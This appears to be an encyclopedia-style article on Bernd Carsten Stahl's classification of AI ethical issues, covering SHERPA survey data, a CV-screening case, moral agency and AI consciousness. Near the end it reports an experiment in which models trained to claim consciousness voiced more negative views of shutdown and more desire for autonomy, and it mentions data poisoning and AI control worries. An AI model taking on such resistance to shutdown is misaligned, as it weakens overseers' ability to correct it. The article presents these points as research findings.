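# Bernd Carsten Stahl's three-way classification of AI ethical issues

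## How Stahl arrived at three categories

Bernd Carsten Stahl's three-way classification sorts the ethical issues that people raise about artificial intelligence into three groups: issues that follow from the technical features of machine learning, general issues of living in a digital world, and metaphysical issues, such as whether a machine could be conscious. Stahl, a scholar of technology ethics, worked out the scheme at De Montfort University in Leicester and had moved to the University of Nottingham by 2023.

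Stahl, Andreou and colleagues (2020) complained in *Artificial intelligence for human flourishing* that AI ethics had produced too many issues and proposed remedies for scholars or practitioners to keep an overview. They wanted to group issues that call for similar responses, so that a company or legislature could see which ones it should deal with. The article appeared online in the Journal of Business Research in December 2020. A fuller version followed in March 2021, when Stahl (2021) set out the three categories in *Ethical Issues of AI*, the fourth chapter of his book *Artificial Intelligence for a Better Future*.

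### Three meanings of "AI"

In the book's second chapter, Stahl reviews existing definitions of AI and finds no agreed one, partly because people disagree about what intelligence is. Rather than settle on one, he distinguishes three things people mean by "AI" and lists the features of each that raise ethical questions.

One meaning of AI is machine learning, Stahl's main example of narrow AI. Narrow AI replicates a specific cognitive process and does not carry over easily to other tasks. A system that has learned to tell cats from dogs cannot spot cancer in a pathology image unless someone retrains it. Stahl picks out three features of machine-learning systems. They are opaque, because even experts cannot fully follow their inner workings. They are unpredictable, which he attributes to this opacity, because it is hard to infer the output from the input without understanding the workings.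 They also need large datasets and a lot of computing power. Stahl wrote this before general-purpose language models came into wide use, and "narrow" describes those models poorly.

Another meaning is general AI, which would match human intelligence across many domains. Stahl also calls it "good old-fashioned AI", a name most writers use only for the method of manipulating symbols by logical rules. This is confusing because general AI is a goal that people may pursue by any method. In the fourth chapter, however, he says general AI may build on the old symbolic approach but need not. The features he lists for general AI are questions about what intelligence is, what it means to be human, what reality is and what we can know about it. No general AI existed when he wrote, so he had little else to list.

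The remaining meaning is the loosest, and Stahl admits that it is not strictly about AI in a technical sense. People also use "AI" to refer to self-driving cars, software that screens job applications, and predictive policing, in which police forces use data to forecast crime. He calls these converging socio-technical systems, meaning combinations of AI, other technologies, people and institutions. They have narrow AI at their core, but Stahl is interested in how the whole system affects society. These systems are autonomous in the weak sense that things happen to people without any identifiable person having decided on them. They can manipulate people by shaping their options, often without their noticing, as a search engine does when it determines what a user sees. They can also have a large social impact.

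Each meaning then yields one category of ethical issues.

| Meaning of "AI" | Features Stahl gives it | Category of issues |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning (narrow AI) | Opacity, unpredictability, need for large datasets | Machine-learning issues |
| Converging socio-technical systems | Autonomy, manipulation, social impact | Digital-world issues |
| General AI | Questions about intelligence, human nature, reality and knowledge | Metaphysical issues |

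Stahl does not claim that the three meanings refer to separate things. Machine learning is part of most converging systems, and he allows that it may be the route to general AI. He describes the difference between machine learning and converging systems as mainly one of perspective. An analyst can view the same policing tool as a statistical model or as a change in how the police treat a neighbourhood.

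### The evidence from SHERPA

Stahl also drew on interviews and surveys from SHERPA, an EU-funded project he led on ethical and human rights issues in "smart information systems", its name for AI combined with big data. He wanted to go beyond literature reviews and find out what people who work with AI mean by its ethical issues. He relied mainly on a set of case studies and the first round of a Delphi study, a multi-round survey of experts that starts with open questions and then narrows and ranks the answers.

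The team carried out ten case studies of organisations that use AI, each in a different field, including agriculture, insurance, government, retail and the monitoring of employees. The researchers interviewed at least two people in each organisation, aiming for one technical expert on the system and one person with a managerial view. Stahl reports 42 interviewees in total. Members of the team then reviewed one another's draft reports to keep the cases comparable. Privacy came up as an issue in all ten cases.

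For the Delphi study, the team asked experts on AI and ethics to name the three most important ethical or human rights issues that AI or big data raises. According to Stahl, the survey went to 250 experts from industry, policymaking, civil society and technical fields, of whom 93 engaged with it and 41 gave usable answers. The published counts differ. In the journal article, Stahl and colleagues report 22 interviewees, 231 invited experts and 145 responses. In the project's own account, *Delphi Study Report*, Santiago, Stahl and colleagues (2020) also give 231 invitations but report that 100 people began the survey. All three accounts give the same number of usable answers, 41, and the analysis is based on those.

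Lack of transparency received the most mentions, with 19. Lack of privacy received 17, as did bias and discrimination, and loss of human decision-making received 12. The team combined these answers with the findings of the case studies, merged similar items in group discussion, and gave each a label and a short definition. This produced a list of 39 issues, including lack of privacy, disappearance of jobs, potential for military use, negative impact on democracy, cost to innovation and "'Awakening' of AI".

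Santiago and colleagues filed two answers under that last entry. One respondent anticipated an "intelligence explosion" and asked how humans would live with machines that had intentions of their own. The other asked whether we are able to control AI, especially machine learning and deep learning. The report treats this second question as one about the immediate future, and it does not depend on machines "awakening". The team's definition for the next round covered the singularity (runaway self-improvement by AI), machine consciousness, superintelligence and humanity's future relationship with technology, but it left out control. The nearest remaining entry was a catch-all for unforeseeable adverse impacts. The experts therefore never rated loss of control as a separate issue, and we can infer little from their verdict on "awakening" about how seriously they took it.

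Stahl found the list of 39 issues interesting as a first overview but of little use beyond that. It doesn't include reasons why any item is a problem. It mixes near-certainties, such as trouble with data protection, with diffuse worries, such as harm to democracy. Who should act is easy to see for only some of the items. Many are legal issues as well as ethical ones. A flat list cannot help anyone set priorities, so he used the three meanings of "AI" to give it some structure.

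### How the experts scored the issues

The Delphi study had two more rounds. In round 2, between March and June 2020, 26 experts gave usable ratings of the 39 issues. They scored each issue from 1 to 5 for reach (how many people it affects), significance (how much it affects them) and attention (how likely it is to lead to public debate). The overall score was the simple average of the three.

| Issue | Reach | Significance | Attention | Overall |
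|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of personal data | 4.27 | 4.38 | 3.50 | 4.05 |
| Lack of privacy | 4.19 | 3.85 | 3.85 | 3.96 |
| Lack of access to and freedom of information | 3.96 | 4.20 | 3.40 | 3.85 |
| Bias and discrimination | 3.60 | 4.40 | 3.40 | 3.80 |
| Impact on democracy | 4.08 | 4.15 | 3.16 | 3.80 |
| "Awakening" of AI | 2.78 | 2.74 | 3.52 | 3.01 |

"Awakening" came 35th overall. It had the lowest scores for reach and significance but the fourth highest for attention, which measures publicity rather than seriousness. Averaging in attention raised its rank, since it would have come last on the other two measures alone.

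Stahl, Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence*, report confidence intervals of between 0.14 and 0.2 and warn that many of the gaps between items are too small to support an exact ranking. By that standard, the issue ranked last for reach is tied with "prioritisation of the 'wrong' problems", which scored 2.79. The last place for significance is firmer, because the next issue scored 3.00. The true intervals may be wider than reported. With about 25 raters per issue, intervals that narrow would require the experts to have differed from one another by only half a point or so, which is unusually close agreement on a five-point scale. The questionnaire also listed "power relations" and "power asymmetries" as separate issues with word-for-word the same definition, so the difference between their scores, 3.53 and 3.67, gives a rough indication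 of how imprecise the ratings are.

Santiago and colleagues read the low score for "awakening" as a sign that the experts took "most important" to mean most relevant to Western societies now and in the near future. That seems right, and it would also explain the low score for human rights violations in the supply chain, such as the treatment of the people who mine the materials and build the devices. These violations scored 3.00 overall, just below "awakening". They are already happening, but far from the European users most of the answers focused on.

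Round 3, in September and October 2020, did not cover the issues. The experts were asked to choose three measures for immediate action from a list of fifteen, and 43 people replied. Methods for systematically testing AI systems came first with 16 votes, ahead of frameworks and toolkits for developers with 13. In a Delphi study, participants normally see the group's answers and reconsider their own, which moves the group towards agreement. Here the experts received a summary of the round 2 scores but could not revise their own, so the ranking of the issues rests on a single survey of 26 people.

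Stahl and colleagues call the lack of a clear expert consensus their most striking finding. The experts agreed to some extent on the main concerns but very little on what to do about them. In round 1 they named regulation more often than any other remedy, yet no regulatory measure made the top fifteen in round 2. One explanation Stahl and colleagues offer is that "AI" is too broad a concept to be a useful starting point, because the issues depend on what one means by it. Stahl had based his classification on much the same idea.

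### From the list to the scheme

The three categories seem to have come from the view of AI that Stahl and colleagues started with, rather than from their data. They say that they began with an inclusive view that took in machine learning, broader socio-technical systems and general AI, which are the three meanings of AI that the categories use. They write in the journal article that it "emerged" during their research that the issues fall into types, but they describe no procedure that produced three groups from the data, and they say that they did not re-analyse the underlying studies. They first submitted the article on 18 January 2020, three days after round 1 of the Delphi study closed, so the experts' answers can hardly have shaped the first draft.

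In the book, Stahl distinguishes the meanings of "AI" in chapter 2, presents the list of issues in chapter 4, and then maps the issues to the meanings. The interviews and surveys are good evidence that people worry about these 39 issues. They can also indicate how many issues belong in each category. In the article, more than half of the issues from the case studies fall into the digital-world category, which somewhat surprised the authors. But the interviews and surveys cannot show that there should be three categories, because the categories come from the meanings of "AI". The metaphysical category would have a place in the scheme even if nobody had mentioned "awakening", and none of the ten organisations treated such questions as a current priority.

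The wording changed slightly between the article and the book, as did some of the content. The article's abstract lists "specific issues" in the application of machine learning, "social and political questions" in a digitally enabled society, and "metaphysical questions about the nature of reality and humanity". The book calls them issues arising from machine learning, general issues of living in a digital world, and metaphysical issues. The article traces the machine-learning issues to opacity and the need for data, and the book adds unpredictability. The article introduces the metaphysical group partly as a matter of what machines should be allowed to do, whereas the book ties it to the nature of being and of humanity.

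The article also relates the categories to three levels of governance: the individual, the organisation and society. Stahl and colleagues found that organisations can handle many machine-learning issues themselves and that digital-world issues mostly need public policy, but that any level of governance may be relevant to any category.

Stahl calls the mapping from meanings of AI to ethical issues "heuristic, i.e. problem-solving", and warns that the relationships are more complex in practice than his diagram suggests. He describes the categorisation as "not authoritative" and says others are possible, including one that orders the issues by how soon they arise. By 2023 he and his co-authors were warning that the technologies, issues and remedies had become too numerous for "simple classifications". Their survey of the issues in the same article still follows the order of his three categories,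 from the properties of AI techniques to large socio-technical systems to general AI, but doesn't use the three labels.

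## Issues from machine learning and from living in a digital world

An issue belongs in Stahl's machine-learning category if it follows from a technical feature of machine learning, namely its opacity, unpredictability or need for large datasets. It belongs in the digital-world category if it comes from the way a society builds and uses large systems that contain AI. In the table at the end of his chapter, Stahl assigns 12 of SHERPA's 39 issues to machine learning, 26 to the digital world and only one, "awakening", to the metaphysical category.

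### From technical features to harms

Stahl begins with privacy. Training datasets often contain personal data that someone could misuse. A risk more specific to AI is that systems can find patterns that reveal things people never disclosed. Stahl's example is a 2009 study in which Jernigan and Mistree claimed to identify people's sexual orientation from their Facebook friendships. Such systems can also link anonymised records to the people they describe, so removing names from a dataset may not protect anyone.

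Holding personal data raises security questions. Stahl accepts that these arise for any computer system, but machine learning adds new weak points. In a poisoning attack, for instance, someone tampers with the training data so the model learns the wrong thing.

The reliability of machine learning is harder to check than that of ordinary software, which engineers can test by confirming that a given input produces the expected output. Stahl doubts that this works for machine learning, because the outputs are hard to predict. He adds that a system that learns may later react differently to the same input. This applies only to systems that keep learning while in use, and many do not. The results also depend on the quality of the training data, which can be difficult to establish.

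Stahl gives the example of a system that looks for markers of disease in pathology. In research conditions, with well-labelled training data, it may perform as well as a trained pathologist or better. It may do worse in a clinic, where the samples may differ from its training data. This is an ethical issue because patients depend on the result. Stahl suggests that this problem is one reason few medical AI systems were in clinical use when he wrote.

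Stahl also writes that machine-learning systems are "by definition not transparent". This is too strong for machine learning as a whole, since anyone can read a short decision tree learned from data, but it fits the large neural networks he mainly has in mind. Companies can add to the opacity by refusing to let outsiders examine their models. If nobody can explain a result, it is hard to hold anyone accountable for it or to notice bias. The bias itself usually has another source, such as prejudice in the past decisions from which a system learns.

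People may not think to look for some of this bias. In their journal article, Stahl and colleagues imagine a diagnostic system that discriminates by blood type and a dating system that prefers people of a certain height. They ask how anyone would know to check for such biases, and whether all of them would be wrong.

The last item, safety, concerns physical harm, for example from a self-driving car or a system that controls critical healthcare. Stahl expected this issue to become more prominent as machine-learning systems came into physical contact with more people.

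### From the use of large systems to harms

Stahl chose the label "living in a digital world" because most of the issues in this category are linked to AI but not confined to it. Unemployment is the best-known example. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in the 1950s that competition from computers would make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke". That had not happened when Stahl wrote, but he thought the current fear was new because AI threatens the better-paid work of middle-class professionals. He treats the outcome as partly an empirical question, since jobs may change rather than disappear. Any new jobs would also raise questions about who gets them.

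Economic power is a related worry. AI needs a lot of data and computing power, so the companies that already have both are best placed to profit from it. Stahl notes that the stock market value of Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Facebook rose by $3 trillion between March and August 2020, although he concedes that this may reflect the stock market more than AI. He considers it more important that such companies can use what they know about people to narrow those people's choices.

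This can happen unintentionally with search engines, because the results they display influence what users consider relevant and what they do next. Providers exploit this influence when they display paid content more prominently. But even a search engine without advertising would have to put some results first and others where few people look. Stahl gives a milder example of a city that uses AI to steer visitors away from congested streets. The aim is good, but visitors move around less freely, and businesses in the quieter districts may lose customers they depend on.

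Under justice, Stahl discusses predictive policing and probation, where AI can worsen the position of already disadvantaged groups. He also discusses unequal access to technology between countries, generations, and urban and rural areas. Under democracy, he points to Cambridge Analytica, which used Facebook data to try to influence elections. Robots in care homes could leave residents with less human contact. AI can save energy by making processes more efficient, but it also consumes a lot of resources.

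Stahl sets out one argument for autonomous weapons, that robots could save soldiers' lives, and three against. The weapons may be unreliable, they may make it easier to start a war, and it may never be right to kill people on the basis of a machine's output. The reliability objection would fit equally well in the machine-learning category.

Economic power is even harder to classify. Stahl traces its concentration to AI's need for data and computing power, one of the technical features that define machine-learning issues. Much of AI's energy use has the same cause. If issues were classified only by cause, both would belong in the machine-learning category. Stahl's placement makes more sense if issues are classified by who could address them. A developer can retrain a biased model but can do little about the market position of the firms that own the data centres.

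### Software that screens CVs

Software that screens CVs falls under both categories. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Stahl et al., 2023) describes a company that trained a tool on CVs from the previous ten years to shortlist job candidates. The tool showed gender bias, which the company tried to correct. It eventually gave up because the tool was incompatible with the company's commitment to diversity.

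The bias is a machine-learning issue. A model trained on ten years of applications and hiring decisions will pick up whatever the successful candidates had in common, including traits that have more to do with being a man than with doing the job well. Opacity makes this hard to spot, because the applicant sees only the rejection and the employer may see only a score.

Other problems with the tool come from how the employer uses it, and these are digital-world issues of oversight and exclusion. If the software rejects people and nobody reviews the rejections, applicants lose a chance of work even though no identifiable person decided against them. When many employers buy the same product, one applicant may be turned down by all of them for the same reason.

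Stahl says that machine learning and converging socio-technical systems differ mainly in perspective. He is right about the tool but less convincing about the issues, because a company can solve one kind and be left with the other. If its engineers removed every trace of gender bias, a process that nobody oversees would still reject applicants. If the company replaced the model with a simple list of required keywords that anyone could read, the learned bias and the opacity would be gone, but the lack of oversight would remain.

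Bias is harder to assign to one category. Stahl lists "bias and discrimination" under machine learning, but "unfairness" and "negative impact on vulnerable groups" under the digital world, and a woman whom the software rejects for being a woman suffers all three. He also uses biased probation decisions as an example in both categories. Stahl and his co-authors used discrimination in job applications as an example of a machine-learning issue, but *The Ethics of AI Value Chains* (Attard-Frost and Widder, 2024) puts what appears to be the same CV software, which it attributes to Amazon, under economic issues in the digital-world category.

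In the journal article, Stahl and colleagues concede that privacy does not fit into a single category either. It touches all three because it comes up in individual projects, is a question for society and its laws, and arguably rests on needs that are part of human nature. Stahl later moved further from separating issues by technology, proposing in *From computer ethics and the ethics of AI* (2022) that the field focus on socio-technical systems instead of technical artefacts such as computers or AI. On that approach, the bias in the CV tool would be one part of a problem with how the company hires.

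### The version with benefits

Attard-Frost and Widder organise a literature review using a fuller version of the scheme, which they cite as "Stahl et al. (2022)". According to their reference list, this is *Organisational responses to the ethical issues of artificial intelligence* (Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues, 2021), which the journal AI & Society accepted in January 2021 and included in its 2022 volume. The paper reports how the organisations in SHERPA's ten case studies dealt with ethical issues.

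The paper keeps the three categories of issues and adds benefits as a fourth heading, on the grounds that governing AI has to preserve its benefits as well as limit its harms. Attard-Frost and Widder list six benefits: new insights from data, efficiency, economic gains, environmental gains, contributions to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and "AI for Good". Leaving aside the metaphysical issues, they divide the harms into eight types and 30 sub-types.

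| Category | Type of harm | Sub-types |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Control of data | Misuse of personal data, lack of privacy, security, integrity |
| Machine learning | Reliability | Poor-quality data, inaccurate data, inaccurate predictive recommendations, inaccurate non-individual recommendations |
| Machine learning | Lack of transparency | Bias and discrimination, lack of accountability and liability |
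| Digital world | Economic issues | Unemployment, concentration of economic power, ownership of data and intellectual property |
| Digital world | Justice | Effects on the justice system, access to public services, effects on vulnerable groups, distribution, economic participation |
| Digital world | Human freedoms | Loss of freedom and autonomy, physical harm, effects on health, lack of access to information, less human contact |
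| Digital world | Broader societal issues | Military use, effects on the environment, effects on democracy |
| Digital world | Unknown issues | Unforeseen harms, cost to innovation, criminal and malicious use, prioritising the wrong problems |

The list of harms is shorter than the one in Stahl's book, which has 38 items in these two categories. The book also discusses benefits but leaves them out of its table. Most of the other differences are items placed in a different group within the same category. For example, ownership of data is a justice issue in the book and an economic issue here.

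The book and the paper, however, classify physical harm differently. In the book, it is the only item under safety, a machine-learning issue. In the paper, Stahl and colleagues use injuries from autonomous vehicles as an example of a threat to human freedoms, a digital-world issue. Both placements are defensible, since a crash may result from a model's error or from a decision to allow such cars on public streets. But Stahl was working on both texts in 2020, so the difference suggests that the two tests do not determine an issue's category, even when the person who devised them applies them.

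### Who should act

The journal article matches each category with measures and with those who should take them, roughly as follows.

| Category | Who should mainly act | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning issues | Developers and the organisations that use their systems | Data protection impact assessments, security standards, testing and review, methods for explaining results |
| Digital-world issues | Governments and regulators | Consumer protection, competition, data protection and human rights law, with new laws where these fall short |
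| Metaphysical issues | Nobody in particular | Early warning signs or trigger points that would call for more attention |

Stahl and colleagues consider machine-learning issues the easiest to address in many cases, because suitable measures already exist. Data protection has its own laws and procedures, and the ISO 27000 family of standards covers information security. Discrimination is less straightforward, since an organisation first has to work out which differences to look for. SHERPA's recommendations, *How can we ensure that AI is ethical and supports human rights?*, similarly distinguish between issues that may have simple solutions, those that will need political intervention, and those that may be impossible to resolve.

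Stahl and colleagues overstate their case about digital-world issues. They write that individuals and organisations cannot deal with these issues, but add shortly afterwards that action at those levels must supplement public policy. The CV case supports the second, weaker claim. An employer can easily have a person review the software's rejections, which would deal with much of the oversight problem, but it cannot do much about applicants whom other employers' software also rejects. The bias is also not purely a matter for the employer, because many countries prohibit discrimination in hiring.

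Responsibility for machine-learning issues must also be divided. Stahl distinguishes the developer, who builds a system, from the deployer, who decides how to use it, and the user, who benefits from it. With a self-driving car, these might be the manufacturer, a company that offers rides, and a passenger. The deployer controls the risks but may understand the technology far less than the developer. When a CV screener is faulty, job applicants have the most to lose, but they fit none of these roles.

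Security and transparency each came up in nine of the ten case studies, whereas none of the 14 issues that the journal article assigns to the digital world came up in more than six. The organisations concentrated on data protection and security, and mostly chose technical measures. According to Stahl and colleagues, these included encryption, removing names from data, and k-anonymity, which makes each person's record indistinguishable from those of several others. One company hired outsiders to look for weaknesses in its systems, and another sent its staff fake phishing emails as a test. Some organisations also set up ethics boards or consulted the people their systems affected. In three cases, every interviewee was a technology expert with no background in ethics, which may help explain the preference for technical solutions.

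The interviewees knew about the wider policy questions but were not actively working on them. They also did not mention risk management or impact assessments in connection with AI ethics. Stahl and his co-authors point out that the interviewees' organisations may well have used both without thinking of them as ethics. In the book, Stahl suggests that risk management could be a good place to deal with AI ethics, because most organisations already have it. However, it covers risks to the organisation, not to society. For example, an employer that relies on it has much more reason to worry about being sued for discrimination than about what happens to the people its software rejects.

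## Metaphysical issues: consciousness, responsibility and the singularity

Stahl calls his third category "metaphysical" because its issues concern the nature of reality and of human beings, and how far people can understand either. Most of them arise from the idea of general AI. They include whether a machine could be conscious, whether it could be morally responsible for its actions, and what would happen if AI became far more intelligent than people. The category also covers changes to people through human enhancement or brain-computer interfaces. In the journal article, Stahl and colleagues add transhumanism, which aims to overcome the limits of the human body. They suggest that theology may be the best discipline for studying transhumanism's more religious ideas, such as an immortal human essence that is separate from the body.

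Stahl does not consider these issues urgent, but he includes them partly because they touch on basic questions of ethics and humanity, which makes them thought-provoking for experts, the media and the public. His other reason is that discussing them requires clearer thinking about concepts needed for today's AI, such as autonomy and responsibility. He suspects that some scholars avoid the subject because it is a staple of science fiction and they fear looking unserious.

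Stahl spends little time on the singularity. In the usual story, AI learns to improve itself, each improvement speeds up the next, and the result is a conscious superintelligence that might help people, destroy them as competitors or ignore them. Stahl thinks such speculation mostly reveals the speculator's worldview. He moves on to whether such a machine could be responsible for its actions, because the same question arises for self-driving cars. Most of his discussion of the category is therefore about responsibility, with only a few sentences on consciousness or danger.

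### Stahl's argument about responsibility

Stahl notes that philosophers usually require a responsible agent to understand the situation, play a causal role in it, be free to think and act, and have the power to act. He argues from the account of ethics in *Concepts of Ethics and Their Application to AI* (Stahl, 2021), the third chapter of the book, rather than applying these conditions to AI. On that account, people know that they are vulnerable and will die, recognise that others share this fate, and use ethics to shape a social world that takes these shared features into account. A moral agent must therefore not only choose between options but also understand what its choice means for itself and others, and have an emotional relationship to them.

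The argument runs as follows:

1. Humans develop and use ethics because they have bodies, are therefore vulnerable and mortal, and can feel empathy with others who have similar hopes and fears.
2. To be a moral agent, an AI would have to share these characteristics.
3. No current AI does, and none comes close to empathy.
4. So no current AI is a moral agent.
5. Developers can therefore rely on existing rules of human responsibility, accountability and liability.

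Stahl accepts that computers have long been far better than people at calculation, but thinks this is irrelevant to whether they are moral agents. He does not rule out artificial moral agents, though they would have to be very different from current computers.

### The moral Turing test

In Alan Turing's original test, a judge holds a written conversation with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. In 2000 the philosopher Colin Allen and colleagues proposed a moral version, which restricts the conversation to morality. The machine counts as a moral agent if judges cannot identify it more often than chance. An advantage of this test is that people don't have to agree on what morality is before using it.

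Stahl (2004), in *Information, Ethics, and Computers*, doubted that a computer would pass a moral Turing test any time soon. In his example, someone pushes an old lady off the pavement into the road. To judge this, we need to know whether a skater was about to hit her, whether she asked to be pushed, or whether the person wanted a lorry to run her over. No algorithm can settle in advance which facts matter. People can tell because they are part of the situation, but computers, he argued, process data without grasping its meaning. He thought that to grasp it, a computer would have to take part in human life and language, which would require a body, emotions and an ability to learn, so that it could develop morally much as people do.

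This prediction now looks doubtful, since a current language model can easily list the missing facts in the case of the old lady. In the 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, Vincent Müller cites a 2023 study that found no significant difference in perceived value between ethical advice from an AI and from humans. This result suggests that a system can talk sensibly about morality without a body or an upbringing, although it does not amount to passing the moral Turing test.

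Stahl pointed out in 2004 that the moral Turing test measures how a machine talks about morality, which is weak evidence of how it would act. Some people considered moral by their neighbours might fail it because they argue badly. He also thought that a machine able to pass the ordinary Turing test could probably pass the moral one, so the moral version adds little. In the book he concludes that the test does not really address whether a machine can be responsible. Philosophers still disagree about the test. Bohn defends it in *The Moral Turing Test*, and followed this in 2025 with a reply to an article by Diane Proudfoot.

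### Trolley problems and self-driving cars

Stahl also objects to the use of trolley problems in debates about self-driving cars. In the standard version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. A car might face a similar choice between two groups of pedestrians. If ethics means adding up good and bad outcomes, as utilitarians believe, a computer with enough data should be at least as good at ethics as a person. Stahl thinks this is why trolley problems have become so prominent.

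He considers this a misunderstanding. Philippa Foot devised the problem to show the limits of moral reasoning, especially utilitarian reasoning, and it has no single correct answer. Müller similarly describes trolley problems as thought experiments in which the agent knows everything relevant and has only a few options. He doubts that any driver or car will ever have to solve one.

Stahl adds that existing standards of human responsibility can fully resolve the problem, which seems inconsistent with his view that it has no correct answer. He presumably means that these standards can settle who is responsible for the outcome. But a manufacturer also has to decide how its cars should brake and swerve, and thus how to divide the risk between passengers and pedestrians. Liability rules give it a reason to be careful but do not fully determine that choice.

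### Does a moral agent need a body?

Stahl's argument is weakest where it moves from why humans have ethics to who can be a moral agent. Mortality may help explain why people developed ethics, but this does not make it a condition of being responsible. If medicine abolished ageing and disease, people would still keep or break promises, and we would still blame them for cruelty. Stahl concedes that some people have little or no empathy and that some animals share many of the traits he describes. Yet we generally hold such people responsible for what they do, and we do not hold animals responsible.

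A body does not seem essential either. In 2004 Stahl wanted computers to have one mainly so that they could learn what things mean to people, but there may be other ways to learn this. His own list of the usual conditions for responsibility includes neither a body nor mortality.

Müller's conditions for full moral agency are similar to that list: knowledge of the world, control over one's actions and the ability to act on reasons. But he adds sentience, the capacity to feel joy or suffering. Sentience may be the best replacement for Stahl's emphasis on mortality, since a being that could feel nothing would have no stake in praise or blame. This change would also make Stahl's conclusion depend on whether AI is conscious, a question he hardly discusses.

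The conclusion that current AI is not a moral agent may still be right. Müller cites work by Barandiaran and Almendros, who argue, without relying on mortality, that language models do not generate their own norms, are not shaped by their interactions, and are not even individual agents.

Even so, existing rules may not be enough. If a machine is not responsible for a death, perhaps nobody is. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and Robert Sparrow raised the problem for autonomous weapons in 2007. The opacity and unpredictability that define Stahl's machine-learning issues make such gaps more likely, because we usually blame people only for what they could foresee or control. Müller is not convinced that AI creates a lasting problem here, and notes that we need not assume someone is responsible for every event. In 2004 Stahl allowed that there might be good practical reasons to hold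 computers responsible even if they are not moral agents.

Stahl also recognises that combining people and machines raises new questions. If a brain-computer interface uses AI to interpret a person's intentions and gets them wrong, it may be unclear whether the resulting action is that person's. He suggests that such cases may be more interesting for AI ethics than general AI, because they start with someone who is already a moral agent.

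### Could people wrong an AI?

A moral patient is a being to which moral agents have obligations. Babies and many animals are moral patients but not moral agents. Stahl's argument therefore cannot show that AI is not a moral patient, even if it shows that AI is not a moral agent. An AI that lacked empathy and could not die might still be able to suffer.

Stahl says that people can assign a moral status to AI. He writes that they have always done this for non-humans, by treating parts of nature or artefacts as divine or by protecting certain things from certain kinds of treatment. This accounts for the status of a sacred statue, which depends on how people regard it, but not for that of dogs, because a community that decided dogs had no moral status would still wrong them by torturing them. Some philosophers argue that moral status depends on how people relate to a being. Müller asks how far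 such a view can go, and sees a trend towards treating sentience as necessary for moral status.

Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, tried to assess whether AI is conscious by combining evidence from many indicators across different views of consciousness. They found that the evidence was against consciousness in language models from 2024, but not decisively. The evidence against consciousness in ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, was much clearer. The evidence for consciousness was strong in chickens and very strong in humans.

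*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Google DeepMind researchers and the neuroscientist Anil Seth, shows how much such results depend on theory. It sorts theories of consciousness by the level of description that matters: a system's behaviour, its computations, its physical causal structure, its organisation as a living organism, or its interaction with an environment. To illustrate the disagreement, it compares a simulated hurricane, which makes nothing wet, with a simulated calculator, which does add. If consciousness is like addition, the right program could be conscious on any suitable computer, but if it is like a hurricane, a program could only describe it.

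In the group's examples, the probability that current language models have the capacity for consciousness ranges from below 0.01 to about 0.8. The group warns that this range only shows how sensitive the result is to assumptions and is not an empirical estimate. Stahl's emphasis on the body is more relevant to consciousness than to his argument about responsibility. If consciousness requires a living organism, as some theories hold, then the fact that an AI isn't one is a direct reason to doubt that it can feel anything.

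AI systems' statements about themselves do not settle whether they are conscious. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) reports the finding in its title and also cites an experiment in which researchers trained models to claim that they were conscious. The models then expressed more negative views about being shut down and a greater desire for autonomy, although neither was in the training data.

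Some critics, such as DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, reject AI welfare altogether. Suleyman states flatly that AIs do not feel or suffer. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026) objects to Anthropic training its model Claude on a document that describes Claude's moral status as uncertain. He fears that a system trained in this way would expect rights and become impossible to control. The research does not support his certainty about consciousness. His worry about control is more plausible because it concerns behavior and would apply even if the model felt nothing. The experiment with models trained to claim consciousness gives this worry some support.

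In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) think consciousness is unlikely in current neural networks because of their architecture, but they do not rule out artificial consciousness in general. Even a conscious AI, they add, would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, partly because the most advanced systems increasingly resemble swarms. This may be a good argument against giving AI the rights of a person, but it does not show that people have no obligations to AI, since people have obligations to chickens, which are not persons. The lack of a single, stable individual could even make the question more important. Chandaria and colleagues point out that if each conversation with a model involved a separate subject, one widely used model could amount to millions of moral patients.

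Naaman and Pasquale (2026), in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, argue that no test can establish consciousness without further interpretation, so whether an AI is conscious will always be open to dispute. If they are right, people will have to decide how to treat AI without proof. Stahl's examples suggest a different claim, that the decision itself gives AI its moral status.

Anthropic has taken modest precautions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the company published a welfare assessment with Opus 4 and allowed some of its models to end persistently abusive conversations. Naaman and Pasquale note that in 2026 it also banned abusive behaviour towards its models. Such measures are reasonable while they require little effort or sacrifice, but uncertainty about consciousness is a much weaker reason for giving AI legal rights that would be hard to take back.

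### Müller's classification

Müller separates issues that Stahl combines in the metaphysical category. In the 2020 version of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he distinguishes AI systems as objects, meaning tools that people make and use, from AI systems as subjects, which might be moral agents. He treats superintelligence as a separate theme. Nearly all of Stahl's machine-learning and digital-world issues concern AI as an object, so Müller puts bias and unemployment under the same heading. The 2026 revision merges the sections on machine ethics and moral agency but still treats superintelligence separately.

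| Issue in Stahl's metaphysical category | What it asks | Section of Müller's 2026 entry |
|---|---|---|
| Machine consciousness | Can a machine feel anything? | Moral status, machine ethics, responsibility |
| Artificial moral agency | Can a machine be responsible? | Moral status, machine ethics, responsibility |
| Superintelligence and the singularity | What happens if AI far exceeds human intelligence? | Superintelligence and existential risk |
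| Human enhancement | How might technology change people? | Mentioned under superintelligence and existential risk |

Müller's division is better for these issues because whether AI has a mind and whether it is dangerous are different questions. An AI could pursue a harmful goal effectively without feeling anything, and a conscious AI could be harmless. Stahl's category links the two questions through general AI, much as SHERPA's entry on "awakening" covered both machine consciousness and superintelligence.

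There is some reason to consider AI consciousness and the singularity together. Chandaria and colleagues find that many indicators of consciousness overlap with features that general intelligence needs, so on some theories more capable AI would be more likely to be conscious. But the two issues can call for opposite measures. Developers may have to monitor an AI closely or deceive it in tests to find out whether it is dangerous. Doing so may wrong the AI if it is a moral patient, but if it isn't, giving it rights that forbid such tests would make people less safe without protecting anyone.

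## Why the scheme puts long-term concerns last

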